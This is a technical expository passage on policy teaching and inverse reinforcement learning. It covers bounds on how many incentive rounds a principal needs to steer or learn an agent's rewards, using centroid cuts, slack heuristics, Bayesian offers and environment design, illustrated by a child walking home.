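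With several unknown rewards, the consistent set is a solid with flat faces, and the natural counterpart of the midpoint is its centroid, or centre of mass. A flat cut through the centroid can divide the solid unequally. For example, if you cut a triangle through its centroid, parallel to one side, the corner piece has only 4/9 of the area. The smaller piece's share can be lower in higher dimensions, but Grünbaum proved in 1960 that it never falls below 1/e, or about 37%, for a convex solid.

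Zhang and Parkes use this result to show that if the principal always guesses the centroid, every failure removes at least 1/e of the consistent set's volume. After a failure, the remaining reward functions form a convex set that does not contain the centroid, so a flat surface separates the two. A parallel surface through the centroid then has all the remaining reward functions on one side. The failure has therefore eliminated everything on the other side, which is at least 1/e of the volume by Grünbaum's theorem.

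Each failure therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume. The search starts in a box with sides of length 2Rmax, and a cube with sides of length 2δ would fit into that box (Rmax/δ)^|S| times over. The number of failures needed to shrink the volume from the box to the cube is at most

|S| log_b(Rmax/δ), where b = 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58.

This is Zhang and Parkes's bound on the number of rounds. For the four states of the running example, it is about 58 rounds, compared with trillions of cells.

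The simulated walk home in their value-based paper gives a larger example, with up to 16 states, γ = 0.7, ε = 0.01 and Rmax = 4. Then δ = 0.01 × 0.3/1.4, or about 0.00214, and Rmax/δ is about 1,867. The base-b logarithm of 1,867 is about 16.4, so the limit for 16 states is about 263 rounds. Counting cells would give a limit of about 10⁵⁷ rounds.

The precision the principal asks for has little effect on the bound. Making the margin ten times smaller adds about 80 rounds, and raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about 47. The number of states matters more, since doubling it doubles the bound. Whether 263 rounds is few depends on how long a round takes. Even if the child adjusted to each new offer within one school day, 263 rounds would take more than a school year. The bound is a worst case, though, and the principal in Zhang and Parkes's simulations needed far fewer rounds.

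### Protecting the true reward function

Zhang and Parkes infer the bound on rounds directly from the shrinking volume, but a small volume does not by itself force the search to end. The consistent set could become a long sliver around the true reward function that has almost no volume but still contains many wrong guesses. Zhang and colleagues prevent this in their general framework by having the principal discard slightly less of the set after each failure.

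When a guess fails, a flat surface separates the whole cube around it from the reward functions that remain. The principal slides this surface towards the guess until the two almost touch, and cuts there. The cut passes almost exactly through the centroid, so it still removes about 1/e of the volume. But the slide also leaves room for a full cube around each remaining reward function on the side that is kept.

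No cut removes the true reward function or a cube around it, so the remaining volume cannot fall below the cube's. The failures must therefore stop before another one would make the volume smaller than that. For the example with 16 states, the limit becomes 264 rounds instead of 263.

This protection limits the guarantee to targets that some admissible incentive can induce with twice the usual margin, because the principal must be able to steer agents using any reward function in the surviving cube. In the running example, with ε = 0.01, the principal needs a budget of at least 2.02 instead of 2.01 to be sure of success. The argument also requires the whole cube to lie within the limits the principal set at the beginning, so the true rewards must not be too close to Rmax.

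### Finding the centroid

Computing the exact centroid is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No one knows a fast method for any #P-hard problem. Zhang and Parkes cite a 2007 proof by Rademacher. Computing the volume of a solid with many flat faces in many dimensions is also #P-hard, and centroids can be used to compute volumes. If you slice a solid in two, its centroid is the average of the two pieces' centroids, weighted by their volumes. Someone who could find all three centroids could work out the ratio of the volumes. By slicing repeatedly until a piece was simple enough to measure, they could then find the volume of the original solid.

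The principal can get close enough by sampling points uniformly at random from the consistent set and using their average as its guess. Bertsimas and Vempala showed in 2004 that a number of points proportional to |S| is enough. With a probability as close to 1 as the principal likes, any flat cut through the average removes at least a fixed fraction k of the volume, where k is a little less than 1/e. The formula for the bound stays the same, with b = 1/(1 − k). If k were 1/4, the limit of 263 rounds would rise to about 419.

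To pick a random point, a computer starts somewhere inside the solid and takes many small random steps, until its position is almost independent of the starting point. Zhang and Parkes put the total at about |S|⁴ steps per guess, each taking about |S|² operations, or |S|⁶ operations in all. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 17 million operations for 16 states and a trillion for 100. The principal then only has to solve a linear program to find an incentive to go with the guess. The running time is therefore polynomial, but Zhang and Parkes doubt that the approach would scale to large state spaces. They also propose heuristics that need only a linear program.

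In 2009, Zhang and colleagues presented the method for MDPs at greater length. They gave conditions for logarithmic convergence, where the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of cubes. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves it with a probability as high as the principal wants.

### Searching for the best outcome

The procedure so far finds an incentive that induces the target, but that incentive may be expensive. Zhang and colleagues generalise the procedure to a principal that values some outcomes more than others. The agent has unknown parameters θ, which can describe its abilities as well as its preferences. A known function f(θ, e) gives the agent's best decisions in environment e. The principal makes a change Δ to the environment, such as offering a payment, and the agent responds with a decision x. A goal function G(x, Δ) gives the value of the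 result to the principal. When the agent is indifferent between several decisions, the principal plans for the one with the lowest G.

Parents who want their child home but prefer to pay little could set G to 4 minus the payment if he comes home, and 0 otherwise. The principal uses binary search to look for the best achievable value of G. It picks the middle of the possible range and looks for a change that achieves at least that value, using the same cycle of guesses and offers as before. If it finds one, it raises the lower end of the range. If it runs out of parameters for which such a change exists, it lowers the upper end. It stops within a tolerance κ of the best achievable value.

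In their value-based paper, Zhang and Parkes instead raised the required value by the tolerance κ after every success. For goal values between 0 and 4 and a tolerance of 0.25, that could take 16 successes, while halving the range takes 4 steps.

If there are only finitely many possible values of θ, the total number of rounds is at most

⌈log₂⌈(G_u − G_l)/κ⌉⌉ + |I|,

where G_l and G_u are the lowest and highest possible goal values and |I| is the number of candidates for θ. Each round either changes the range of goal values or eliminates a candidate. Parents who knew that their child was one of ten types would need at most 4 + 10 = 14 rounds.

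When θ can vary continuously, Zhang and colleagues again use cubes, requiring the agent's decision to remain optimal for all parameters in a cube around the guess, so that every failure eliminates a cube. The bound has the same form, with |I| replaced by the largest number of cubes that fit into the parameter space without any containing another's centre. This number is finite but usually very large.

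With centroid guesses and the cautious cuts described above, the bound becomes

⌈log₂⌈(G_u − G_l)/κ⌉⌉ × (1 + ⌈log_b⌈(W/w)ⁿ⌉⌉),

where n is the number of unknown parameters, W is the width of a box that contains them all and w is the width of a cube. Here the terms multiply because Zhang and colleagues bound the length of each attempt separately. With 16 unknowns, the same precision as before and four halvings, the limit is 4 × 264 = 1,056 rounds. The principal ends up within κ of the best value it could have reached with twice the usual safety margin.

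Zhang and colleagues apply this to an agent that solves a linear program, such as finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network. The agent's costs are the sum of internal costs, which the principal doesn't know, and external ones such as time or tolls, which the principal can change within limits. The target must be the agent's only optimal plan even if its internal costs differ slightly from the guess. The possible internal costs form a cube of width w around the guess. The principal can't check all of its infinitely many points, and even checking only the corners would take too long, since n costs give 2ⁿ corners. Zhang and colleagues show that it is enough to raise and lower each cost separately by a little more than nw/2 and check that the plan remains optimal in those 2n cases. The costs for which a plan is optimal form a convex set, so a set that contains those 2n points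 also contains the cube, which lies between them. All the conditions are then linear, and the principal can run the search in polynomial time with a sampled centroid.

### Why the bound depends on convexity

For a fixed target policy, the set of reward functions worth guessing is convex, because the admissibility conditions refer only to the target and all the inequalities are jointly linear in the reward function and the incentive.

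This property fails when the principal would accept any of several behaviours. Suppose the parents have a budget of 1 and would accept their child going to either the library or home. If the child's rewards for the park, library and home are 3, 2.5 and 0, they can move him by paying just over 0.5 at the library. If his rewards are 3, 0 and 2.5, they can move him by paying the same amount at home. But a child halfway between the two, with rewards of 3, 1.25 and 1.25, would want more than 1.75 to go to either place, so they cannot move him.

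The reward functions worth guessing now consist of separate pieces, one for each acceptable policy. With 16 states and 5 actions, there are about 150 billion policies. The centroid may fall in a gap between the pieces, where the principal has no useful incentive to offer. The bound in Grünbaum's theorem also doesn't hold for such a set. If nine-tenths of the volume lies close to 0 along some axis and the rest lies close to 4, the centroid is at about 0.4, and a cut through it may remove only a tenth of the volume. If the pieces are more unequal in volume, the share removed can be arbitrarily small.

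The argument with cubes still works, because it doesn't depend on the set's shape. For the problem of finding the best behaviour achievable within the budget, Zhang and Parkes therefore prove only that the search ends. Every round either eliminates a cube or improves the principal's best result by at least κ. Zhang and colleagues call this linear convergence, meaning linear in the number of cubes, which grows exponentially with the number of states. The proof leaves open whether the problem really needs that many rounds.

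Convexity matters in the same way when the principal changes the environment instead of paying the agent. If the principal blocks a street, for example, the child's new route still gives linear constraints on his rewards. Zhang and Parkes note that the search must still end if the set of states stays the same and the change has exactly the effect the principal intended. The logarithmic bound still holds only if the reward functions for which some permitted change can steer the agent to the target form a convex set.

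## How do the heuristics work, and do they beat the guaranteed methods?

In small simulations, principals using the best-performing heuristic needed about ten rounds or fewer on average, while the proven limit for the centroid rule is in the hundreds. This does not show that heuristics beat the centroid rule, because the limit is for the worst case and the 2008 papers by Zhang and Parkes report no trial of the rule. But some heuristics need much less computation, and others work when the principal has no single target in mind, a case where the centroid rule loses its guarantee.

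### A guess with room on both sides

The main heuristic of Zhang and Parkes is two-sided slack maximisation. Slack is the margin by which a reward function satisfies the IRL constraints, or how far the rewards could shift before the agent changed its behaviour. The principal looks for a guess at the agent's rewards that explains everything the agent has done so far by a wide margin, which puts the guess deep inside the consistent set. It also looks for an offer that would make the target policy better than any alternative by a wide margin if the guess is right. When such an offer fails, the principal can rule out a large region around the guess.

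In the running example, suppose the principal has a budget of 4 and wants the agent to go home. It guesses that the park is worth 2 to the agent and the other places nothing, and it offers 4 per period at home. If the guess is right, the agent prefers the park by a margin of 2 without the offer and home by a margin of 2 with it. Changing the guess for the park would widen one margin and narrow the other, so no other guess makes both larger.

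The argument with cubes shows why this helps. With γ = 0.5, a margin of 2 means that an agent whose rewards each differ from the guess by less than 1 would still have gone to the park before the offer and home after it. A refusal therefore rules out a cube with sides of length 2. The slack on the agent's side ensures that the whole cube was still in the consistent set, so every reward function in it is newly ruled out. The minimum margin of 0.01 used earlier guarantees ruling out only a cube with sides of length 0.01, which in four dimensions has less than a billionth of the volume.

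Here the heuristic leads the principal to offer its whole budget at once. The principal offers less when overpaying could make the plan fail, as when parents want their child to walk home through the library instead of along the road. If the child's reward per period, including payments, is 0 on the road and 4 at home, the margin is widest when the reward at the library is 2, halfway between them.

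For a fixed target policy, the principal can find the guess R̂ and the incentive Δ̂ together with one linear program. It maximises

β − λ · Σ |R̂(s)|, with the sum running over all states,

subject to these conditions, in every state and for every action a other than the policy's own:

- γ(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R̂ ≥ β for the agent's original policy π
- γ(P_π′ − P_a)(I − γP_π′)⁻¹(R̂ + Δ′) ≥ β for every earlier offer Δ′ and the policy π′ that followed it
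- γ(P_T − P_a)(I − γP_T)⁻¹(R̂ + Δ̂) ≥ β for the target policy

The budget, the ban on punishments and the limits on the rewards still apply. The single number β is the smallest slack anywhere, so the program cannot gain slack on one side by giving it up on the other. (As before, the published program omits the factor γ.)

The second term penalizes large rewards, with a weight λ that the principal sets. Without it, the program could gain slack by inflating its guess, because doubling every reward doubles the slack on the original policy. The budget limits this only where the target differs from what the agent already does. Too heavy a penalty is also a problem. In the running example, each unit of slack requires one unit of reward at the park, so the objective is β(1 − λ). The program picks the guess described above if λ is below 1, but if λ is above 1, it guesses that every reward is zero,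 which leaves no slack.

In round t, the program has roughly 2t|S||A| constraints, where |A| is the number of actions. With 16 states and 5 actions, the seventh round has about 1,120 constraints, which is a small problem for a standard solver. A principal that samples the centroid must also solve a linear program to find the incentive, in addition to the millions of operations the sampling takes.

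The principal gives up the guarantee that each failure removes a fixed share of the consistent set. If the set is a strip 100 units long and 1 unit wide, a guess has about the same room around it almost anywhere along the strip. The penalty then determines where along the strip the guess falls, and may pull it to the end where the rewards are smaller. A failure there might remove only a hundredth of the strip, while a failed guess at the centroid would remove more than a third.

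### When the principal has no fixed target

Many principals care about results and would accept several kinds of behaviour. In value-based policy teaching, the principal has its own reward G(s) for each state the agent visits, and looks for an admissible incentive that leads the agent to a policy with the highest possible V_G(start), the discounted sum of those rewards. The principal now has to choose the target policy as well as the incentive.

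Zhang and Parkes show that this choice makes the problem NP-hard. They use a version of the knapsack problem in which the principal must pay an agent each item's weight to have it carried. For example, suppose the budget is 10, the items weigh 6, 5 and 5, and their values are 9, 7 and 7. The principal does best to buy the second and third items, for a total value of 14. But the first item has both the highest value and the highest value per unit of weight, so a method that picks by either measure would buy it first and have too little left for another. With many items, no known method reliably avoids this mistake without a search that can grow exponentially. The problem remains NP-hard if the principal subtracts its payments from its own value, as long as a spending limit applies. Zhang and Parkes left open how hard it is without a limit.

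Their mixed integer program handles the choice of policy with a variable X(s, a), which is 1 if the agent takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. Exactly one X in each state must be 1. Write Q(s, a) for the agent's value, payments included, of taking action a and then behaving optimally. Two conditions tie X to what the agent would really do:

- V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)
- V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a))

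Here M is a number larger than any possible difference between two values. If X(s, a) is 1, the M term disappears and V(s) must equal Q(s, a), so the chosen action is optimal. If X(s, a) is 0, the second condition has no effect. The same device makes the program count the principal's value and the expected payments under the policy the agent would choose. Without it, the program would have to multiply unknown values by unknown X's and would no longer be linear.

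When the principal doesn't know R, it again makes guesses and tests them, but it can't stop as soon as the agent does as hoped, because a different incentive might have led the agent to do something even better. The principal therefore considers only guesses under which some admissible incentive would beat its best result so far by at least the tolerance κ, and it stops when none remain. The final result is then within κ of the best value any admissible incentive could secure with margin ε. The search must end no matter how the principal picks its guesses, so using a heuristic inside this loop preserves that guarantee.

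Two-sided slack now takes several steps per round. The principal first looks for the guess with the most slack on the agent's past policies, among guesses that would allow an improvement. It then computes the highest value it could get if that guess were true, and looks for the incentive that achieves this value with the widest margin. Fixing the value first keeps the principal from choosing a worse outcome just because it could induce that outcome more securely. Each step requires an integer program, so the heuristic is no longer quick to compute.

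### The walk home in simulation

Zhang and Parkes tested these ideas on a simulated child walking home from school. The four-by-four map has the school and home in opposite corners, the park two squares from the school, and road everywhere else. The child can move in any compass direction or stay put. At first he goes to the park and stays there.

In two of the three kinds of test problem, the child's reward was between 0.5 and 1.5 for the park and between 1 and 2 for getting home, while the parents' own reward was between −1.5 and −0.5 for the park and between 2 and 4 for home. One of these two kinds gave every stretch of road the same reward, and the other varied it at random. The third kind drew every state's reward at random. The discount factor was 0.7, which makes it hard to get the child to go home. Home is six steps from school, so even a reward of 2 for getting there is worth only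 2 × 0.7⁶, or about 0.24, when he sets out. Staying at the park is worth at least 0.8, ignoring any rewards along the road. Zhang and Parkes set the budget so that it was usually enough to get him to stop at the park and then come home, but rarely enough to get him to skip the park.

Zhang and Parkes compared four heuristics, combining two ways of choosing the guess with two ways of choosing the incentive. The principal guessed either the reward function with the most slack on the agent's side or the one with the highest potential value for the parents. It then either widened the margin on the target's side or skipped that step. Each run ended when the principal had found the best policy and proved it could do no better, or after 50 rounds. They averaged the results over 10 instances for problems with up to 16 states.

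Two-sided slack did best, averaging under 7 rounds at every problem size. The optimistic guess also worked well when the principal widened the margin on the target's side. When an optimistic guess succeeds, the search ends at once, because the principal has already assumed the most favourable rewards that fit the evidence. Without the wide margin, the optimistic guess did poorly on the smaller problems, where it neither found a good policy nor ruled out much in the early rounds. On the larger problems, all four heuristics averaged under 15 rounds. Runs were capped at 50 rounds, so the average for a heuristic that sometimes reached the cap would understate how long it needed.

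Computing time limited the size of the problems more than the number of rounds did. An integer program took about 20 seconds for 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes for 20 states on a 2.4 GHz desktop computer of the time. Four extra states multiplied the time by 12 to 21, and at that rate 30 states would take one to ten days on the same machine. Zhang and Parkes expected exponential growth, since 20 states with 5 actions each allow 5²⁰ policies, or about 95 trillion. They suggested that a tighter limit on the agent's possible rewards would help, because it allows a smaller M. In their experiments, they set that limit at twice the largest reward in the problem.

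When the targets are fixed, the heuristic only has to solve a linear program, so it can handle larger problems. Zhang and Parkes simulated an advertiser that wants a website's publisher to arrange its hyperlinks in a particular way. They reported an average of around 10 rounds for problems with up to 100 states, but only in a footnote to their workshop paper, which omits the experiment's details for lack of space. In 2009, Zhang and colleagues again tested heuristics based on linear programs in a simulated ad network and reported that the heuristics were effective.

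### How fair is the comparison?

For 16 states and the settings of the simulated walk home, the centroid bound is about 263 rounds, and two-sided slack needed fewer than 7. But the bound applies to a principal with one target policy, and the parents in the simulation would accept any policy that served them well. The only proven bound for their problem comes from counting cubes, and it is extremely large.

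The ad network is a closer match because the advertiser has a fixed target. With the precision of the walk home, the centroid bound for 100 states would be about 1,640 rounds, compared with an average of around 10. But a worst-case bound isn't directly comparable to an average, and this bound counts only one flat cut through the consistent set per failure, although a response can supply dozens of inequalities at once. The extra inequalities would help the centroid rule as they help a heuristic, so it might also finish in about 10 rounds. The 2008 results don't include the rule, so they don't show whether it would.

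The simulations were also small and artificial. The simulated child planned perfectly and never changed his mind. Ten instances per setting are too few to reveal any rare cases in which the heuristic gets stuck, which a worst-case bound is meant to cover.

For a fixed target, a principal could get most of the advantages of both methods by using two-sided slack in odd rounds and the centroid in even ones. The heuristic rounds can only shrink the consistent set, so the centroid rounds would still remove their usual share, and the bound would at most double. The principal would compute a centroid only every second round, and in an easy case it might finish after computing just a few. Neither of the 2008 papers tries this. Alternating wouldn't help a value-based principal, for whom the centroid has no such guarantee.

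The case for two-sided slack is therefore mainly practical. With a fixed target, it takes much less computation per round than sampling a centroid, and it needed few rounds in the problems that Zhang and Parkes tried. Its only remaining guarantee is that the search will eventually end, which is too weak to be useful for planning.

### Weighing the cost of each offer

Counting rounds treats every offer as equally costly, ignoring what the principal pays when the agent accepts. Zhang and Parkes suggested that future work use a Bayesian framework, in which the principal assigns probabilities to the agent's possible preferences. Reddi and Brunskill built one for their simpler model, in which the agent has a default action and several alternatives. The principal wants to minimize expected total cost over a given number of rounds, so it values information only for the savings it brings later. In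 some other methods for choosing questions for an agent, information counts as valuable in itself.

Suppose a landlord pays $200 a month for a tenant's usual heating and would pay $100 at a lower setting. The landlord believes that one tenant in ten would accept $20 a month to use the lower setting, and that the rest would want $80. An offer of $80 is sure to succeed and brings the monthly cost to $180. An offer of $20 saves another $60 a month if the tenant accepts, but costs an extra $20 in the first month if the tenant refuses. The expected saving is 0.1 × $60 = $6 a month, and the expected one-time loss is 0.9 × $20 = $18. The landlord should try the low offer only if more than three months remain. Over a year, trying it saves $54 on average.

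With more possible incentives, the landlord has to plan a sequence of offers. In general, this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which some relevant facts are hidden. POMDPs are usually very hard to solve, but Reddi and Brunskill show that theirs is much easier. If there is one alternative action and K possible incentives, each response only raises the lower limit or reduces the upper limit on what the agent would accept, so the principal's beliefs depend only on the starting probabilities and these two limits. Five possible incentives give only 15 pairs of limits, so the principal can treat each pair as a state of an ordinary MDP and calculate the best plan exactly. This takes time proportional to K³ when there is no final round.

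At least one optimal plan does all its experimenting first and then keeps the same offer. If a principal planned to repeat a safe offer for a few rounds before trying a lower one, it could try the lower offer first and benefit from any saving for longer.

The problem is harder with several alternatives, because the number of states can grow like K²ᴺ, where N is the number of alternatives. Reddi and Brunskill therefore propose an approximation called SEQ-MDP. The principal starts with the action that would cost it least, apart from the incentive, and must find the smallest acceptable incentive for that action before trying the next. It can also stop at any point and keep the best deal it has found. With this approximation, the number of states grows only like N²K³.

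The approximation has a guarantee of its own, expressed in cost. Compared with the best possible plan, it adds at most

N(c_default − c₁) + Σ (δₖ − δ₁), with the sum running over all K incentives,

where c_default is the principal's cost when the agent keeps to its default, c₁ is the cost of the cheapest alternative, and δ₁ is the smallest incentive. The proof describes one simple plan. The principal offers the highest incentive for the cheapest action and lowers it step by step until the agent refuses. It then moves to the next action, which the agent dislikes less, and continues downwards from there. This plan meets at most one refusal per action, which gives the first term, and overpays at most once at each level of incentive, which gives the second. The SEQ-MDP plan is at least as good, and its extra cost stays below this limit however many rounds there are.

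Reddi and Brunskill compared their methods with two simpler ones in simulations averaged over thousands of runs. A greedy principal made whichever offer had the lowest expected cost in the current round. A "diagnose-and-act" principal first found the smallest acceptable incentive for every action by a procedure like binary search, then kept to the cheapest deal. The greedy method was close to optimal when few rounds remained and further from optimal as the number grew. Diagnose-and-act did badly in short interactions, which ended before it had finished gathering information, and did better in long ones.

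With three alternatives and five incentives, the cost of the SEQ-MDP approximation was statistically indistinguishable from the optimum for every number of rounds tested. The formula allowed an extra cost of 7, equal to three and a half rounds of the default behaviour. With five alternatives and three incentives, the approximation did slightly worse than the optimum but significantly better than the two simple methods. As the number of alternatives or incentives grew, it also took much less time to compute than the exact plan.

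These results depend on two assumptions that Zhang and Parkes do not need: the principal knows how the agent ranks the actions, and the actions the agent likes better always cost the principal more. The simulations also drew each agent's true preferences from the probability distribution the principal believed, so they don't show how the methods would perform if those beliefs were wrong. If a landlord were wrongly certain that a tenant would refuse $20, the plan would never include that offer, and the landlord would keep paying $80 without discovering the mistake.

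## How few rounds can suffice, and does changing the environment help?

The centroid rule may need hundreds of rounds in the worst case, while the heuristics finished in about ten on average. Neither figure shows how few rounds could be enough, but a counting argument gives a lower bound. The argument does not come from the literature, but it assumes only that the principal sees the agent's whole policy in each round.

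An agent with |A| actions in each of |S| states has |A|^|S| possible policies. The principal can therefore see at most that many different responses in one round, and at most |A|^(|S|T) different series of responses in T rounds. Each series leads it to one estimate of the reward function. If every reward has to be right to within δ, an estimate is good enough only for reward functions inside a cube with sides of length 2δ, and (Rmax/δ)^|S| such cubes fit into the box of possible reward functions. The principal needs at least as many series as there are cubes:

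|A|^(|S|T) ≥ (Rmax/δ)^|S|, and so T ≥ log(Rmax/δ) / log|A|.

In the simulated walk home, Rmax/δ is about 1,867 and the child has five actions, so at least 5 rounds are needed. The number of states cancels out because a larger environment has more rewards to learn, but the agent also reveals its choice in more states.

This lower bound on the number of rounds applies to a principal that wants to learn every reward. A principal that only wants to get the child home may need fewer rounds, because the same offer can work on many different children. The argument also doesn't show that any method can achieve the bound, because it counts every policy as one the principal could induce.

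For 16 states, the centroid limit is 263 rounds, about 56 times the exact floor of 4.7. A factor of 3.5 arises because a cut through the centroid may leave 63% of the volume, whereas an even five-way split would leave 20%. The remaining factor of 16 is the number of states. The proof uses only one flat cut from each failed offer, however many states the response covers. To remove this factor, every response would have to cut the consistent set in about as many independent directions as there are states. With 16 states, such cuts would leave less than a thousandth of the volume.

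In a fixed environment, the inequalities from one response tend to overlap. On a map of streets, the child's turns at ten corners may all depend on how much more he likes the park than home. The inequalities would be independent only if the agent faced a separate choice in each state and the principal could balance each choice without disturbing the others.

### Rebuilding the environment

Amin and Singh create such choices by changing where the agent's actions lead. Their principal makes no payments. It can set any transition probabilities for the environment, and it observes the agent's policy under each setting. Changing the transitions also reveals the shaping terms that a principal cannot detect using payments.

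The method begins by finding the agent's best and worst states. The principal pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is permanently or move to the other state in its pair. In the running example, suppose the rewards are 0 at the start and, as before, 3 at the park, 2 at the library and 1 at home. If the principal pairs the start with the park and the library with home, the agent's choices show that it prefers the park to the start and the library to home. In the next experiment, the principal pairs the park with the library and learns that the park is best. Finding the best of d states this way takes about log₂ d experiments, and a similar process of elimination finds the worst.

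The principal then makes the best and worst states permanent, so an agent that enters either one never leaves. In every other state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that lands it in the worst state with probability α and in the best state otherwise. Economists use the same device, the standard gamble, to measure a person's utility. With α at one half, the gamble is worth 1.5 per period. The agent turns it down at the library, which is worth 2, and accepts it at home, which is worth 1. The principal next offers better odds at the library and worse odds at home. Each experiment halves the range of possible values for both the library and home at once, and would do the same for any number of other states.

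Finding every reward to within ε this way takes O(log(d/ε)) experiments, meaning that the number grows no faster than log(d/ε), up to a constant factor. For 16 states and the precision of the walk home, about 19 experiments would be enough, with 8 to find the best and worst states and 11 to halve the ranges. But the rewards are on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, so the principal cannot tell from them how much to pay.

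Amin and Singh call this principal omnipotent and consider such power unrealistic. No parent, for example, can rearrange a town so that a child at any corner must either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to either the park or the worst place he knows. The method also relies on each state's reward being the same however the agent reaches it.

The second method is for a principal with a limited set of environments. Before each experiment, it calculates how much of the consistent set each environment would rule out if the agent gave the least informative response, and picks the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction. This greedy rule works fairly well because an experiment never rules out more reward functions late in a series than it would have earlier. If the best possible strategy guarantees some reduction in volume with n experiments, the greedy rule comes within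 ε of that reduction after n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the volume of the starting box. For example, it needs 24 experiments to come within 1% of V of what five ideal experiments achieve.

When many rewards are unknown, though, a small volume can leave each one very uncertain. In 100 dimensions, a box with 1% of the original volume can still be 95% as wide in every direction. The guarantee is also relative, so if none of the available environments reveals much, the greedy rule won't either.

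Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on a grid of 100 squares where the principal could build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes and ten settings of the estimation method. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had an error of about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. An estimate that found the large reward and missed a small one would have an error of 1, so the random mazes gave the principal little reliable knowledge of the small rewards. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes and was still improving at 25.

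### Adding known rewards to unknown ones

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows that a principal can also use known rewards to test many states in parallel. The principal is a machine that carries out tasks for a person, and the person is the agent whose reward function the machine has to learn. Each task has a known reward function R, and the person wants the machine to maximise θ + R, where θ is unknown and stays the same across tasks. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers the courtesy of not boxing in other cars. Mathematically, R works like an incentive function with no budget limit and no ban on punishments.

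When the machine can choose the tasks, it needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations to find θ, up to an added constant, to within ε in every state. This bound does not depend on the number of states. The proof uses one environment in which the person can stay in a state permanently or move permanently to a reference state. The machine fixes the reference state's reward at 0 and adds a known reward R(s) to every other state s. If the person stays in s, then θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and if the person leaves, it is at most 0. The machine then adjusts R(s) separately in each state, which halves the range of possible values for every θ(s) at once.

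If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find all of them to within 0.01. The counting argument gives the same minimum for two actions, because log(100)/log(2) is about 6.6, which rounds up to seven. Payments alone can therefore achieve the minimum if the layout gives the agent a separate choice in each state. A principal that isn't allowed to fine the agent could add 1 to every payment, including at the reference state, without changing any choice, but it would need a budget large enough to cover the increase.

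### When someone else sets the tasks

Usually the machine cannot choose its tasks. In Amin and colleagues' setting, it proposes a policy for each task it is given. If the policy's value per period is more than ε below the best possible, this counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The machine tries to make few mistakes in total, and it may never learn rewards that its tasks do not involve.

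The machine keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions, that contains every reward function θ still possible. For each task, it acts as if the ellipsoid's centre were the person's true θ. When it makes a mistake, the person's demonstration is better than the machine's policy under the true θ, but no better under the centre. The known reward R is the same in both comparisons and cancels, so the true θ must lie on one side of a flat surface through the centre. The machine discards the other side and encloses what remains in the smallest ellipsoid that can contain it.

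With d unknown rewards, each mistake multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). No cut removes a reward function within ε/2 of the truth in every state, which keeps the volume from shrinking forever. Amin and colleagues conclude that the machine makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, which is O(d² log(d/ε)). For 15 unknown rewards and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 3,500. It is so high partly because enclosing the remaining half in a new ellipsoid brings back some reward functions that the machine had ruled out. In 15 dimensions, a mistake is sure to reduce the volume by only about 3%.

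The limit on mistakes would be lower if the machine kept the consistent set itself, instead of an ellipsoid, and acted on the set's centroid. Grünbaum's theorem guarantees that each mistake would then shrink the set by at least 37%, and the rest of the proof would still work. The limit would be d log_b(4/ε), with b ≈ 1.58 as before, or about 196 mistakes in the same example. However, the ellipsoid is much easier to calculate.

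No method can remove the remaining factor of d when someone else sets the tasks. Amin and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least as fast as d log(1/ε). In the proof, an adversary asks about one state at a time and sets the known reward so that the machine has an even chance of being wrong about whether the person would choose that state. In each pass through all d states, the machine makes d/2 mistakes on average and halves each range once, so reaching a precision of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) passes. The factor of d arises because each task tests one state instead of all of them. The bound holds even if the agent has only two actions.

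Zhang and Parkes's principal has more freedom than this machine because it chooses the incentives, but it cannot redesign the environment. In a similar setting, where the environment is fixed and known rewards can be chosen freely, Amin and colleagues prove that O(d² log(d/ε)) rounds can be enough to identify θ. The accuracy depends on how much the agent's policies differ in the time they spend in each state. If the policies barely differ in some direction, the error in that direction can be many times ε. Neither this result nor the lower bound settles whether a principal with payments and a fixed map needs close to 263 rounds.

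Two further problems arise when the person can show only single runs, not a whole policy. The machine's run may go badly by chance even if its policy is good, so the person judges single actions and counts a mistake when an action is worse than the best one by more than ε. And if the person demonstrated the task from the beginning, the run might never reach the state where the machine went wrong, so Amin and colleagues have the person take over in that state and continue for ln(12/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, or 24 steps for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.7. The machine averages a batch of these runs before it makes each cut. With probability 1 − p, it makes at most about (d²/ε²) log(d/(pε)) mistakes, ignoring constants and a smaller logarithm. The new factor of 1/ε² is 10,000 when ε is 0.01, so requiring high precision makes this bound much larger.

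### Looking for the most costly uncertainty

The greedy rule treats all reward functions as equally worth ruling out, even those that would never lead to a different decision. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by what the principal's ignorance would cost there. The principal assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions and looks for the environment T that solves

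max over T of min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)].

Here V*(R, T) is the value of the best policy for reward function R, and V(π, R, T) is the value of policy π. The expected difference between them, called the Bayesian regret, is what the principal would lose on average by choosing one policy without knowing R. The principal then watches the agent in the environment where the lowest Bayesian regret that any policy can achieve is largest.

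Suppose the parents know that their child gets a reward of 3 at the park but think he is equally likely to get 2 at the library and 1 at home, or the reverse. With all the roads open, he goes to the park either way, so the regret is 0 and watching him would teach them nothing. If they close the road to the park, either destination they pick for him is worth 1.5 on average, while his own choice is worth 2. The regret is then 0.5, so they should close that road and watch. If they closed every road, he could do nothing and the regret would be 0, so the rule avoids impossible environments without a separate condition to exclude them.

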